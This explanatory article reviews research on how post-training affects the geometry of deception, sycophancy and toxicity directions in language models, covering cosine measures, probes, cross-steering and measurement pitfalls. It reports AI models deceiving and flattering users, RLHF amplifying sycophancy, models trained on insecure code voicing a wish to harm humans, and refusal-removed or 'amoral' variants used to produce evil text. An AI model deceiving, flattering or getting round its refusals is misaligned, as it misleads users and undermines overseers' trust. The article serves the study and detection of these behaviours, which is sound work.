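# How post-training changes the separation of behavioral trait directions in language models

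## Base models, post-training and trait directions

Trait directions are vectors in a language model's activation space that correspond to behavioural traits such as deception, sycophancy or toxicity. The further the model's activations lie along one of these vectors, the more its output tends to show that trait. Researchers use trait directions to detect unwanted behaviour and to change it, because adding a positive multiple of the vector to the activations usually brings out the trait.

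Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to behave as a chat assistant. It is still unclear whether post-training changes how far apart the trait directions lie. It might merge them into one axis from helpful assistant to villain, leave them where they were, or move them further apart. The published results are mixed, and most are indirect because they come from studies of one trait at a time or of only one of the two models.

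### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next one. It therefore continues whatever text it is given, and answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

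To predict text well, a language model needs to represent something about the people who write it. Honest people, liars, flatterers and bullies all write on the web, and the next sentence depends on which of them is writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a base model to an author who must model the psychology of every character in a story. This gives us reason to expect trait directions in a base model before it is trained as an assistant.

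Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as next-token training on prompt-response pairs. SFT has the same objective as pretraining but uses different text, from which the model learns the format of a conversation and the style of the example answers.

Preference optimisation works on whole answers. People, or other models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements, so that any answer gets a score, and then train the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Either way the model now gets examples of what to avoid, which SFT does not supply. RLHF has a simple idealised form,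 which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis:

new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β controls how strongly training changes the probabilities, and Z makes them add up to one. This training reweights answers that the starting model could already give, so an insult with a low reward becomes rare. The formula does not specify what happens to the model's internal representation of insults.

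The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model. For example, the checker tests whether a maths answer is correct, and it does not score politeness.

In practice, the stages overlap a little. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models at every stage of training, which makes them convenient for before-and-after comparisons. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then "midtraining" on another 100 billion, including instruction data and reasoning traces added "to lay groundwork for post-training". SFT, DPO and RLVR come after that. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-style text, and a comparison that starts from it may miss part of that text's effect.

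### How to make a trait direction

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a vector of some thousands of numbers for each token, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Researchers usually take trait directions from the residual stream at one layer, in the middle of the stack or somewhat later.

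Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow what has become the usual recipe. They write instructions that call for a trait and instructions that call for its opposite, and let the model respond under both. The instruction for the trait comes in five phrasings, each combined with the same 20 prompts. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team discards responses that fall short on either. They average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining responses, separately for the two sets, and subtract:

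trait direction = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The subtraction largely cancels what the two sets have in common, such as language and topic. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same subtraction to 53 traits, including evil, sycophantic, humorous, optimistic and conscientious. Both works call the result a persona vector. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii's team adapts the method for them by describing a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and having the model continue a passage about what Alex would do.

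Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions. Two toxic answers give activations of (5, 3) and (7, 5), with a mean of (6, 4), and two civil answers give (1, 0) and (3, 2), with a mean of (2, 1). The toxicity direction is the difference between the means, (6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3). If deceptive answers average (2, 6) and honest ones average (2, 1), the deception direction is (0, 5).

The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (4, 3) and (0, 5), this gives (4×0 + 3×5) ÷ (5×5) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. In thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine close to 0, so 0.6 would be a large overlap.

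Subtraction always yields a vector, but the vector may not be meaningful. Researchers therefore test it by steering. They add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model generates text, and check whether the trait increases.

### Deception, sycophancy and toxicity

Deception here means leading someone to believe something that the model's own information contradicts. Toxicity means abuse, such as insults, threats and open contempt. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. They note that some researchers also use the word for seeking approval or matching a user's stance when no factual error is involved.

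Deception, toxicity and sycophancy can each occur without the others. For example, a laptop maker's support assistant might answer three customers. The first suspects a faulty battery, and the assistant's instructions include a recall notice for that battery. It replies, "Thank you for checking, but we know of no problem with this model." This is deceptive, but it is polite and contradicts the customer. The second asks where to find the list of recalls, and the assistant gives the right page but adds, "any idiot could have found this". This is toxic, but it is accurate and not flattering. The third says the silver case looks far better than the black one, and the assistant agrees, as it would have if the customer had preferred black. This is sycophantic in the broad sense, but it doesn't insult anyone or hide anything about the laptop.

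Sycophancy and deception overlap in practice. An assistant that endorses a user's false belief despite having the correct fact available is both sycophantic and deceptive. Published vectors also rarely match the terms "sycophancy", "deception" and "toxicity" exactly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use "evil" to cover harm and manipulation, with deception as one of the means. Their closest trait to toxicity is "impolite", which refers to a rude or hostile tone.

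### The merging hypothesis and its rivals

The merging hypothesis is that post-training pulls distinct bad traits onto a single axis from assistant to villain. Part of the case for it comes from the training signal. A rater who dislikes a lie, an insult or empty flattery can only prefer the other answer, and the reward model turns all these judgements into a single number. Since the same score penalises all three behaviours, the simplest way for a network to reduce them may be to represent them as one trait.

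The other part of the case concerns the particular character that post-training teaches a model to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. That character lacks all three traits. Marks and colleagues also argue that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They point to models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm humans, apparently because the same sort of person might do both. If training on one bad behavior makes the whole character worse, the directions for bad traits could well line up.

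Neither argument is conclusive. A single score can suppress three behaviours in three separate ways, and the link between sabotaged code and malice most plausibly comes from the text that the base model learned to predict.

Post-trained models may inherit the separation between trait directions from their base models. People who lie in novels and news reports are often cruel as well, so a language model may represent the two traits with a shared component before any post-training. Lu's team found that the main axes of variation among 275 characters were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, but they ran both versions on text that the post-trained version had written, which could make the two look alike. In Olmo 3, Moskvoretskii's team found that the evil and impolite directions moved in parallel during pretraining, while the sycophantic direction stayed close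 to where it began. This suggests that some traits are entangled and others distinct before post-training starts. The team tracked these directions only in the base model, so how post-training affected them is unknown. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-trained models reuse representations from pretraining, but they note that reused representations may be the easiest to find with current methods.

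Post-training might instead separate the traits, because it penalises toxicity but can reward flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, and describes OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light training pressure in the idealised setting above, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments. Training that lowers toxicity and raises sycophancy does not benefit from an axis along which both rise or fall together.

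All of this concerns how often a behaviour occurs, but a behaviour can become rarer or more common while its direction stays the same. Inferring geometry from these frequencies requires an extra assumption, and the argument that the training signal merges trait directions relies on the same assumption.

The three accounts predict different cosines between trait directions. In the simplest case, each trait direction is the sum of a shared good-versus-bad component of length *a* and a trait-specific component of length *b*, and all these components are orthogonal. The cosine between any two traits is then *a*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²), which rises from 0.2 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 to 0.8 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. If post-training merges the directions, the cosine should rise between the base model and the post-trained one. If the overlap is inherited, the cosine should already have its final value in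 the base model. If post-training separates the directions, the cosines should fall, probably unevenly, with sycophancy moving away from toxicity while deception and toxicity stay close.

A high cosine between two trait directions is weak evidence on its own that the traits have merged. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base towards 24 different traits and measured how each run shifted the activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines between these shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because the runs shared a common drift that made up about half the length of each shift.

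The same team's behavioural results also suggest more than one axis. They pushed traits up or down in three newer models and analysed how 19 traits changed together. The changes fell into three groups: sycophancy moved with narcissism and power-seeking, spitefulness moved with punitiveness and opposite to agreeableness, and honesty moved with cooperation. The groups were much the same in Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, which fits the idea that post-trained models inherit this structure better than the idea that post-training merges traits. However, this evidence comes from what the models wrote, not from their internal trait directions, and the supervised fine-tuning runs alone supported only one or two groups.

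### Separation and persistence

Separation is how distinct two traits' directions are within one model, while persistence is how similar one trait's direction, such as the deception direction, is before and after post-training. Researchers often report persistence, and readers draw conclusions about separation from it.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions in Llama 3.1 8B at several stages of training. The truthfulness direction hardly changed. A classifier built on the base model's activations sorted true from false statements about cities in the post-trained model with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one built on the post-trained model's own activations. The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, had very low similarity between the base model and its successors. Moskvoretskii's team found that vectors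 from the Olmo 3 base model still steer its SFT, DPO and RLVR descendants. These findings are about whether individual directions persist through post-training, so they don't show whether any trait's direction moved closer to another's.

Two trait directions can have high persistence and still move much closer together. If deception and toxicity are 60 degrees apart in the base model, a cosine of 0.5, and post-training turns each 15 degrees towards the other, each direction has a cosine of 0.97 with its base-model version. Most people would describe both as preserved, but the angle between them has halved to 30 degrees and their cosine has risen to 0.87. Post-training could also turn both directions by 90 degrees the same way, which would reduce persistence to zero without changing their separation.

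Post-training can change the angle between two trait directions by at most the sum of the angles by which the two directions turn. If both traits have a persistence of 0.9, each direction turns by about 26 degrees, so the angle between them can still change by up to about 52 degrees. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emotions. Simple classifiers detected emotion in both base and instruction-tuned models, but alignment training had rearranged the geometry of the representations.

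## How to measure whether two trait directions are separate

Two trait directions can differ in where they point, in how a text scores along them, or in how adding them to a model's activations changes its output. The same pair can look separate on one of these measures and merged on another, so any claim that two traits have merged depends on the measure used.

### Plain and Mahalanobis cosine

The plain cosine is easy to compute because it requires no text or labelled examples once the two directions have been found. Both directions should come from the same layer, since the same coordinate can have different roles in different layers. Noise in the estimated directions pulls the cosine towards zero.

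A bigger weakness is that the plain cosine counts every dimension equally. Activations vary a great deal in some dimensions and hardly at all in others. If every text gives nearly the same value in some dimension, it makes little difference whether two trait directions agree there. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting the dimensions according to how much the activations vary:

Mahalanobis cosine of u and v = uᵀΣv ÷ √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

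Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on some dataset. It records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. If all dimensions vary equally and independently, the formula reduces to the plain cosine.

A direction's reading on a text is the dot product of the direction with the text's activation. The Mahalanobis cosine of two directions is the correlation between their readings across the dataset.

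Suppose four texts have the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The variance is 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. Let the deception direction be (1, 1) and the toxicity direction be (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so their plain cosine is 0. But the deception readings are 4, 2, −2 and −4, and the toxicity readings are 2, 4, −4 and −2, so a text that scores high on one also scores high on the other. The Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.8. The plain cosine can also be the higher of the two. On the same texts, the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a plain cosine of 0.8 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.

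A drawback of the Mahalanobis cosine is that it depends on the dataset as well as on the directions. It also captures only linear relationships. If activations are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, the readings along two orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, but a reading near the maximum on one forces the other close to zero. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses this case to prove that orthogonal directions can have statistically dependent readings.

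### Transfer from one trait to another

A probe is a linear classifier. It defines a direction along which examples of a trait should score high and other examples low. To test whether a probe transfers between traits, researchers train it on deceptive and honest answers, then use it unchanged to rank toxic and civil ones.

The usual score is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen toxic answer a higher reading than a randomly chosen civil one. If two toxic answers have readings of 5 and 2 and two civil answers have readings of 3 and 1, the toxic answer has the higher reading in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the answers backwards, so the traits are still related.

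Measuring transfer requires labelled examples of both traits, and a probe may transfer better from one trait to the other than in reverse. Transfer also depends on the datasets. If the toxic answers in the test set are also lies, a probe that detects only deception will score well on them.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used transfer to check which cosine is the better measure. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with ten datasets. Five contained true and false claims of different types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer for the user's. In another, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. The other three were existing deception tests, including one about insider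 trading. The team tested each probe on the other datasets and compared its AUROC on each with the cosine between that probe and the one trained on the test dataset.

A linear fit to AUROC had an R² of 0.98 with the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.56 with the plain cosine. Most of the plain cosines were close to zero whether or not the probes transferred. For example, a probe trained on definitional claims scored 0.99 on empirical ones, and a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored only 0.60 on definitional claims, but the plain cosine was nearly the same in both cases.

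The explanation is that the activations have a low effective dimension. Each activation has 8,192 coordinates, but most of the variation lies along far fewer directions. Ying and colleagues put the number below 100 in one place and below 200 in another. A probe's weights along the thousands of other directions hardly affect its readings, so training does little to constrain them, but the plain cosine still counts them. Suppose two probes have identical weights along 100 directions and unrelated weights, of the same typical size, along the other 8,092. Their plain cosine will be about 100 ÷ 8,192, or 0.01. If the activations vary only along the 100 shared directions, the probes' readings will be identical and their Mahalanobis cosine will be 1.

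The near-perfect line also has a mathematical explanation, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out. Take a probe from one dataset and test it on another that has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, with bell-shaped readings in each class. Let *s* be the gap between the two classes' mean readings, divided by the typical spread within a class. Then

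AUROC = Φ(*s* ÷ √2)

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ *s* ÷ √(4 + *s*²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation holds when the best possible probe separates the test classes by a wide margin, as it did in all their language-model data. Both curves rise steeply around zero and then flatten, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, roughly AUROC = 0.5 + 0.56 × the Mahalanobis cosine. When *s* is 1, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. When *s* is 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92.

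This follow-up covered three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including some on gender and on the topic of a text. R² stayed above 0.93 throughout for the Mahalanobis cosine, but ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 for the plain cosine. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the second trait, and anyone with those examples can measure the AUROC directly. The result is therefore better read as evidence that the Mahalanobis cosine measures something real about the two directions than as a way to predict AUROC.

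It applies less well to the trait directions in most persona research, which are differences between mean activations. The validation used logistic regression, which fits a direction to separate the classes and accounts for the spread of the data. With difference-of-means probes, R² fell to 0.79. Replacing the full covariance with the covariance within each class also lowered R², to 0.83. The datasets included several kinds of lying, but none tested toxicity against deception. A comparison of those traits would benefit from training logistic regression probes alongside the usual directions and reporting both.

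### Overlap between subspaces

A single direction may not be enough to represent a trait. Lies about arithmetic and lies about cities may give somewhat different deception directions, which together span a plane. Adding more datasets extends the plane to a higher-dimensional subspace.

To compare two subspaces of dimension *k*, take *k* perpendicular unit vectors that span the first one and make them the columns of a matrix U₁. The projector P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ keeps the part of any activation that lies inside the subspace and removes the rest. With P₂ defined in the same way for the other trait,

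overlap = trace(P₁P₂) ÷ *k*

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. In between, it is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which are the angles between the best-matched directions in the two subspaces. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, use this formula to compare one behaviour's subspace at different points in training, which is a question of persistence. Applied to two traits in one model, it measures separation.

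Subspaces can have the same average overlap even when they are arranged differently. A floor and a wall share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is 0.5. Two planes in four dimensions can also have an overlap of 0.5 without sharing a line, if both principal angles are 45 degrees. The overlap also ignores sign, because the cosines are squared. For single directions, it is the squared cosine, so a sycophancy direction exactly opposite to the toxicity direction would count as complete overlap.

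Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of *k* divided by the number of dimensions in the surrounding space. For ten-dimensional subspaces, that is about 0.001 in 8,192 dimensions but 0.1 in 100 dimensions. Chance overlap is therefore higher than in the full space for methods like that of Wang and colleagues, which first select a few dozen coordinates and build the subspaces inside them.

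Another test is to delete one behaviour's subspace and check which behaviours can still be detected. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) did this for three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim although the model knows better, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. In the later layers of Qwen3-30B, deleting one behaviour's subspace made that behaviour undetectable but left the other two easy to detect. In the early layers, deleting the subspace for one kind of agreement also made the other kind harder to detect.

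The cosines changed with depth in the same way. The main directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and about 0.07 by layer 25, and then moved somewhat closer again. A team that measured at only one layer could have reported that the directions were the same or that they were unrelated, depending on the layer.

### Cross-steering

None of these measures shows what the model does with a direction. Cross-steering does. Researchers steer the model along one trait's direction and then score the output for every trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues summarise the result as a ratio:

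selectivity = change in the target behaviour ÷ largest change in any other behaviour

The ratio divides the change in the target behaviour by the change in the most affected other behaviour, both in percentage points. A denominator below 1 counts as 1, so that a tiny side effect doesn't produce an enormous ratio. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across layers, and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. For the praise direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the changes were 38.8 and 7.9 points. Reporting both changes alongside the ratio is useful because a direction with almost no effect can still have a fairly high ratio.

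Cross-steering and geometry often lead to different conclusions about whether two directions are separate. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B Instruct along directions for the "Big Five" personality traits. On a five-point scale, the model's openness score was 3.1 points higher when steered towards openness than when steered away from it, and its neuroticism score was 3.5 points lower. When the team made all five directions exactly perpendicular, the differences were still 2.9 and 3.0 points. Another language model did the scoring, and it may tend to judge open-minded answers as less neurotic, which could explain some of the change in neuroticism. *PERSONA* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness by only 18% as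 much as it changed nervousness.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found a more extreme mismatch. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, running as a tool-using agent, along directions for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. No two of these directions had a cosine above 0.086, yet all five, including deference, made the agent less likely to ask the user for help. Yap concludes that they act on a single axis of agency.

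That conclusion looks too strong. Only the directions for tool use and risk came from the same layer, so the cosines between other pairs are weak evidence. Yap also counted an agent as autonomous whenever it asked the user nothing, even if it was too disrupted to call any tool. The persistence and risk directions had the largest effects on this score, but they mostly stopped the agent from asking for help without getting it to do anything else. The other three directions did make the agent act more on its own, so there is probably some shared effect.

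The measures can disagree because two perpendicular directions at one layer can feed into the same computation in later layers, and two directions can overlap mainly in a component that later layers ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, for small interventions, adding such an ignored component to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged, so many different vectors can have the same effect. They also extracted vectors for the same trait by two methods and found cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, with little difference in the measured effects. However, two vectors that both steer weakly would also show little difference, which is an obvious concern when vectors more than 90 degrees apart appear to do the same thing.

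### Several traits at once

With three traits there are three cosines, and with ten there are 45. A common summary starts by putting them in a square table with ones on the diagonal and computing the table's eigenvalues. For three traits the eigenvalues add up to 3, and the largest shows how much of that total a single axis can account for. If every pair of traits has the same cosine *r*, and *r* is not negative, the eigenvalues are 1 + 2*r*, 1 − *r* and 1 − *r*, so

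first eigenvalue's share = (1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3

The share is 33% for perpendicular directions, 47% for directions with a cosine of 0.2, and 73% for directions with a cosine of 0.6. An increase from 47% to 73% due to post-training would be the sort of change the merging hypothesis predicts.

The share depends on both the number of traits and their cosines. For *n* traits whose pairwise cosines all equal *r*, it is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. With cosines of 0.2, the share is 47% for three traits and 28% for ten, so shares from studies with different lists of traits aren't directly comparable.

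The three traits could still be distinct even if the share were 73%. In the previous section's simple model, *r* is the fraction of each direction's squared length that comes from the shared component. At *r* = 0.6, the other 40% is specific to the trait, which may be enough to tell deception from toxicity or to steer one without the other. The shared part could represent badness, but it could also come from a common style of answer or from a general drift like the one Hunter's team found across their fine-tuning runs.

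Different patterns of cosines can also give nearly the same share. If deception and toxicity have a cosine of 0.8 and sycophancy has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them, the share is 63%, about the same as for three equal cosines of 0.45. If all three cosines are 0.6 and sycophancy then reverses direction, its cosines with the other two become −0.6 but the share stays at 73%. The axis now has sycophancy at one end and deception and toxicity at the other, so it no longer runs from assistant to villain. Anyone reporting the share should therefore also report the cosines with their signs.

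The truth probes show that shared and domain-specific directions can coexist. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process to get several general directions. The first was 85% to 100% accurate in every domain. After removing the general directions, they could still train probes that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others.

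Poor transfer is equally weak evidence that no common direction exists. Probes trained on a single type of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the dataset with the dishonest pretence, but a probe trained on all the data did well on all of it. To see how this can happen, suppose deceptive answers are 1 unit higher than honest ones on a shared feature and 3 units higher on a feature specific to deception. Toxic answers are 1 unit higher than civil ones on the shared feature and 3 units higher on a feature specific to toxicity. Each feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best deception probe gives the shared feature a weight of 1, the deception feature 3 and the toxicity feature 0. It relies mostly on the deception feature, which doesn't help detect toxicity, so its AUROC on toxic answers is only 0.59. The shared feature alone would have an AUROC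 of 0.76 on both traits.

But a successful joint probe does not show that the model has one common feature. In the same example, adding the deception probe (1, 3, 0) to the toxicity probe (1, 0, 3) gives (2, 3, 3), which scores 0.95 on both traits, mainly by combining the two trait-specific features. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general truth direction may be a sum of this kind. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, whereas steering along most of the domain-specific directions slightly strengthened it. However, their test used only factual questions, and the general direction had also been fitted to sycophantic lies, so it may just have been a poor match for the task.

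## Why comparisons between base and post-trained models mislead

Suppose the deception and toxicity directions have a cosine of 0.3 in a base model and 0.6 in its post-trained version. Post-training may have moved the two directions closer together, but the models probably also wrote different text in response to different prompts, and one may have produced far more usable responses than the other. Any of these differences can raise the measured cosine even if the directions have not changed.

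### Text source

Researchers usually record each model's activations on responses it wrote itself, which shows how the model represents deception when it deceives. They can instead have both models read the same text, which shows how each represents the same examples.

The two comparisons can give different results because the models write different responses. A base model might write liars as varied as a nervous teenager and a smooth salesman, while a post-trained model might write both its lies and its insults in the voice of a film villain. That voice adds a shared component to the post-trained model's deception and toxicity directions, which raises the cosine between them even if the two models would represent any given text identically. Using the same text for both models removes this problem but can hide a real change. If the post-trained model wrote all of the text, as in the Gemma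 comparison by Lu and colleagues, the structure of that text will appear in both models' directions.

Post-training also changes how a model processes its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model predicted the next token with more certainty when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. In Olmo 3 32B, this difference was absent from the base model and appeared after SFT.

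Who wrote the text also changed directions inside the model. The team sorted positions in a text by eight quantities, such as how surprising the latest token was, and averaged the activations at each level. When the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B read the same web text, these averages had cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When the post-trained model read its own chat responses, all eight cosines with the base model were negative. Because that comparison changes the format as well as the author, the team also compared the model's own responses with another model's responses in the same chat format. The two sets of directions were still nearly orthogonal. These directions track surprise and uncertainty, and trait directions may be less sensitive to authorship. Even so, low persistence between two models that each read their own text is weak evidence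 that training rotated a direction.

The remedy is to run both models on the text that each of them generated. The cosines below are invented to show what we would expect for deception and toxicity under each of three explanations.

| Explanation | Base model reads base text | Base model reads post-trained text | Post-trained model reads base text | Post-trained model reads its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
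| Post-training merged the directions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The post-trained model writes more uniform text | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The directions merge only on the model's own text | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Measuring each model only on its own text gives the first and last columns, which are the same in every row. Distinguishing the explanations requires the middle columns. The third row would still describe a real effect of post-training, but only on text the model itself writes.

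Comparisons are more misleading when the trait text and neutral text used to compute a single direction have different authors. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computes the average displacement between a model's activations on its own answers and on reference answers to the same prompts. If the same author wrote the trait text and the neutral text, most of this displacement cancels when one set of activations is subtracted from the other. But if a post-trained model writes the civil answers and the toxic and deceptive ones come from another source, the displacement is added to both the toxicity and deception directions, which makes them appear to have merged.

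### Prompt format

Moskvoretskii and colleagues derive a base model's trait direction from third-person passages about a character named Alex. This does not match the usual method for post-trained models, where a system prompt before the conversation gives an instruction such as "be rude" and the direction comes from first-person answers.

The format of the source text alone can change a direction a great deal. The same team extracted the evil direction from the Olmo 3 7B base model in three ways: from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues in which Alex speaks, and from short stories. The cosines between the three directions were all below 0.5, although each direction made the model's output more evil. Using a different model to judge the responses had much less effect, and matching directions had cosines of 0.93 or more. A comparison that used descriptions for the base model and dialogues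 for the post-trained one could therefore measure a persistence below 0.5 even if post-training had changed nothing.

Noise may explain some of that disagreement. The team's filter kept 72% of the response pairs for descriptions, 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues, so the dialogue direction may rest on few examples.

The wording of a prompt can also make traits overlap. One of the team's descriptions of an evil Alex says his words are "crafted not to persuade, but to wound", which is close to the impolite trait. If the chat version of the evil prompt mentioned only theft and sabotage, the wording alone would probably make evil and impolite look further apart in the post-trained model.

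The remedy is to use the same formats and wording in both models. A post-trained model can continue a passage about Alex without any chat markers, and a base model can continue a plain transcript of a conversation. Neither format suits both models equally well, so it is worth running both formats and checking whether the change in cosine has the same sign in each.

### Refusals and filtering

Post-trained models may refuse to play the characters that the standard method requires. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a study of 53 traits, gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil". The method therefore had no positive examples to average and produced no evil direction.

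The team extracted an evil vector from Amoral-GPT-OSS, a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b that complies with instructions to be evil. The variant's responses scored 56 out of 100 for evil under the evil instruction and 4 under the opposite one. When the team added the vector to the original gpt-oss-20b, the evil score reached 62 at the best layer and strength. The original model can therefore respond to such a direction even though the usual prompts don't reveal it. But the scores had a standard deviation of 44, and some responses still ended in refusal after the written reasoning turned against complying. The vector may also contain features of the variant's extra training. The team calls the original gpt-oss-20b the "base" model, but OpenAI had already post-trained it, so this comparison doesn't include a base model in the usual sense.

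Partial refusal is harder to notice than complete refusal. Suppose a post-trained model answers only 10 of 100 requests for deception and 10 of 100 for toxicity, mostly where it can treat the request as fiction. The answers for both traits then have a fictional tone that the neutral responses lack, so the two trait directions share a component that reflects this tone. If refusals are kept in the trait sets, the directions share a refusal component instead. Dropping every trait with too few usable responses removes the traits that post-training may have affected most, which makes the remaining geometry look stable.

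Researchers should report how many responses pass for each trait in each model, and compare samples with similar trait scores. They can also separate kinds of compliance. Lu and colleagues built one vector from responses that fully adopted a character and another from responses that showed some of its attributes while still identifying as an AI. A single vector averaged over both kinds of response would depend on their proportions, which post-training is likely to change.

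A post-trained model that would never write an insult can still read one, so researchers can record its activations on existing text instead of asking it to write the examples. Moskvoretskii's team used a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed to draft the evil example stories, because frontier models routinely declined. If the trait examples come from such text, the neutral ones should come from the same source. A direction found this way might only detect toxic text and have no effect on what the model writes, so researchers still need to test it by steering.

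### Unequal reliability

A direction estimated from a few responses contains noise. If the noise in two directions is independent, it leaves their dot product unchanged on average but makes both vectors longer, so their cosine shrinks:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose the deception and toxicity directions have a true cosine of 0.6 in both models, and both directions have a reliability of 0.5 in the base model and 0.9 in the post-trained model. The observed cosine is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in the base model and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in the post-trained model. This increase comes entirely from the higher reliability, but it could be mistaken for a substantial merger of the two directions.

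Reliabilities this far apart are plausible. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out how closely two directions should agree if researchers estimate them from separate halves of the data:

split-half cosine ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n* × *g*²

Here *n* is the number of examples in each class, and *g* is the typical gap between the class means in one dimension, measured in within-class standard deviations. For two estimates that each use *n* examples per class, the 4 becomes a 2. If *g*² is 0.2, ten responses per class give κ = 2 and a reliability of 0.5, while 90 give κ = 18 and a reliability of 0.9. If 10 of a base model's 100 responses pass the filter and 90 of a post-trained model's 100 do, that difference would be enough to produce the false merger above.

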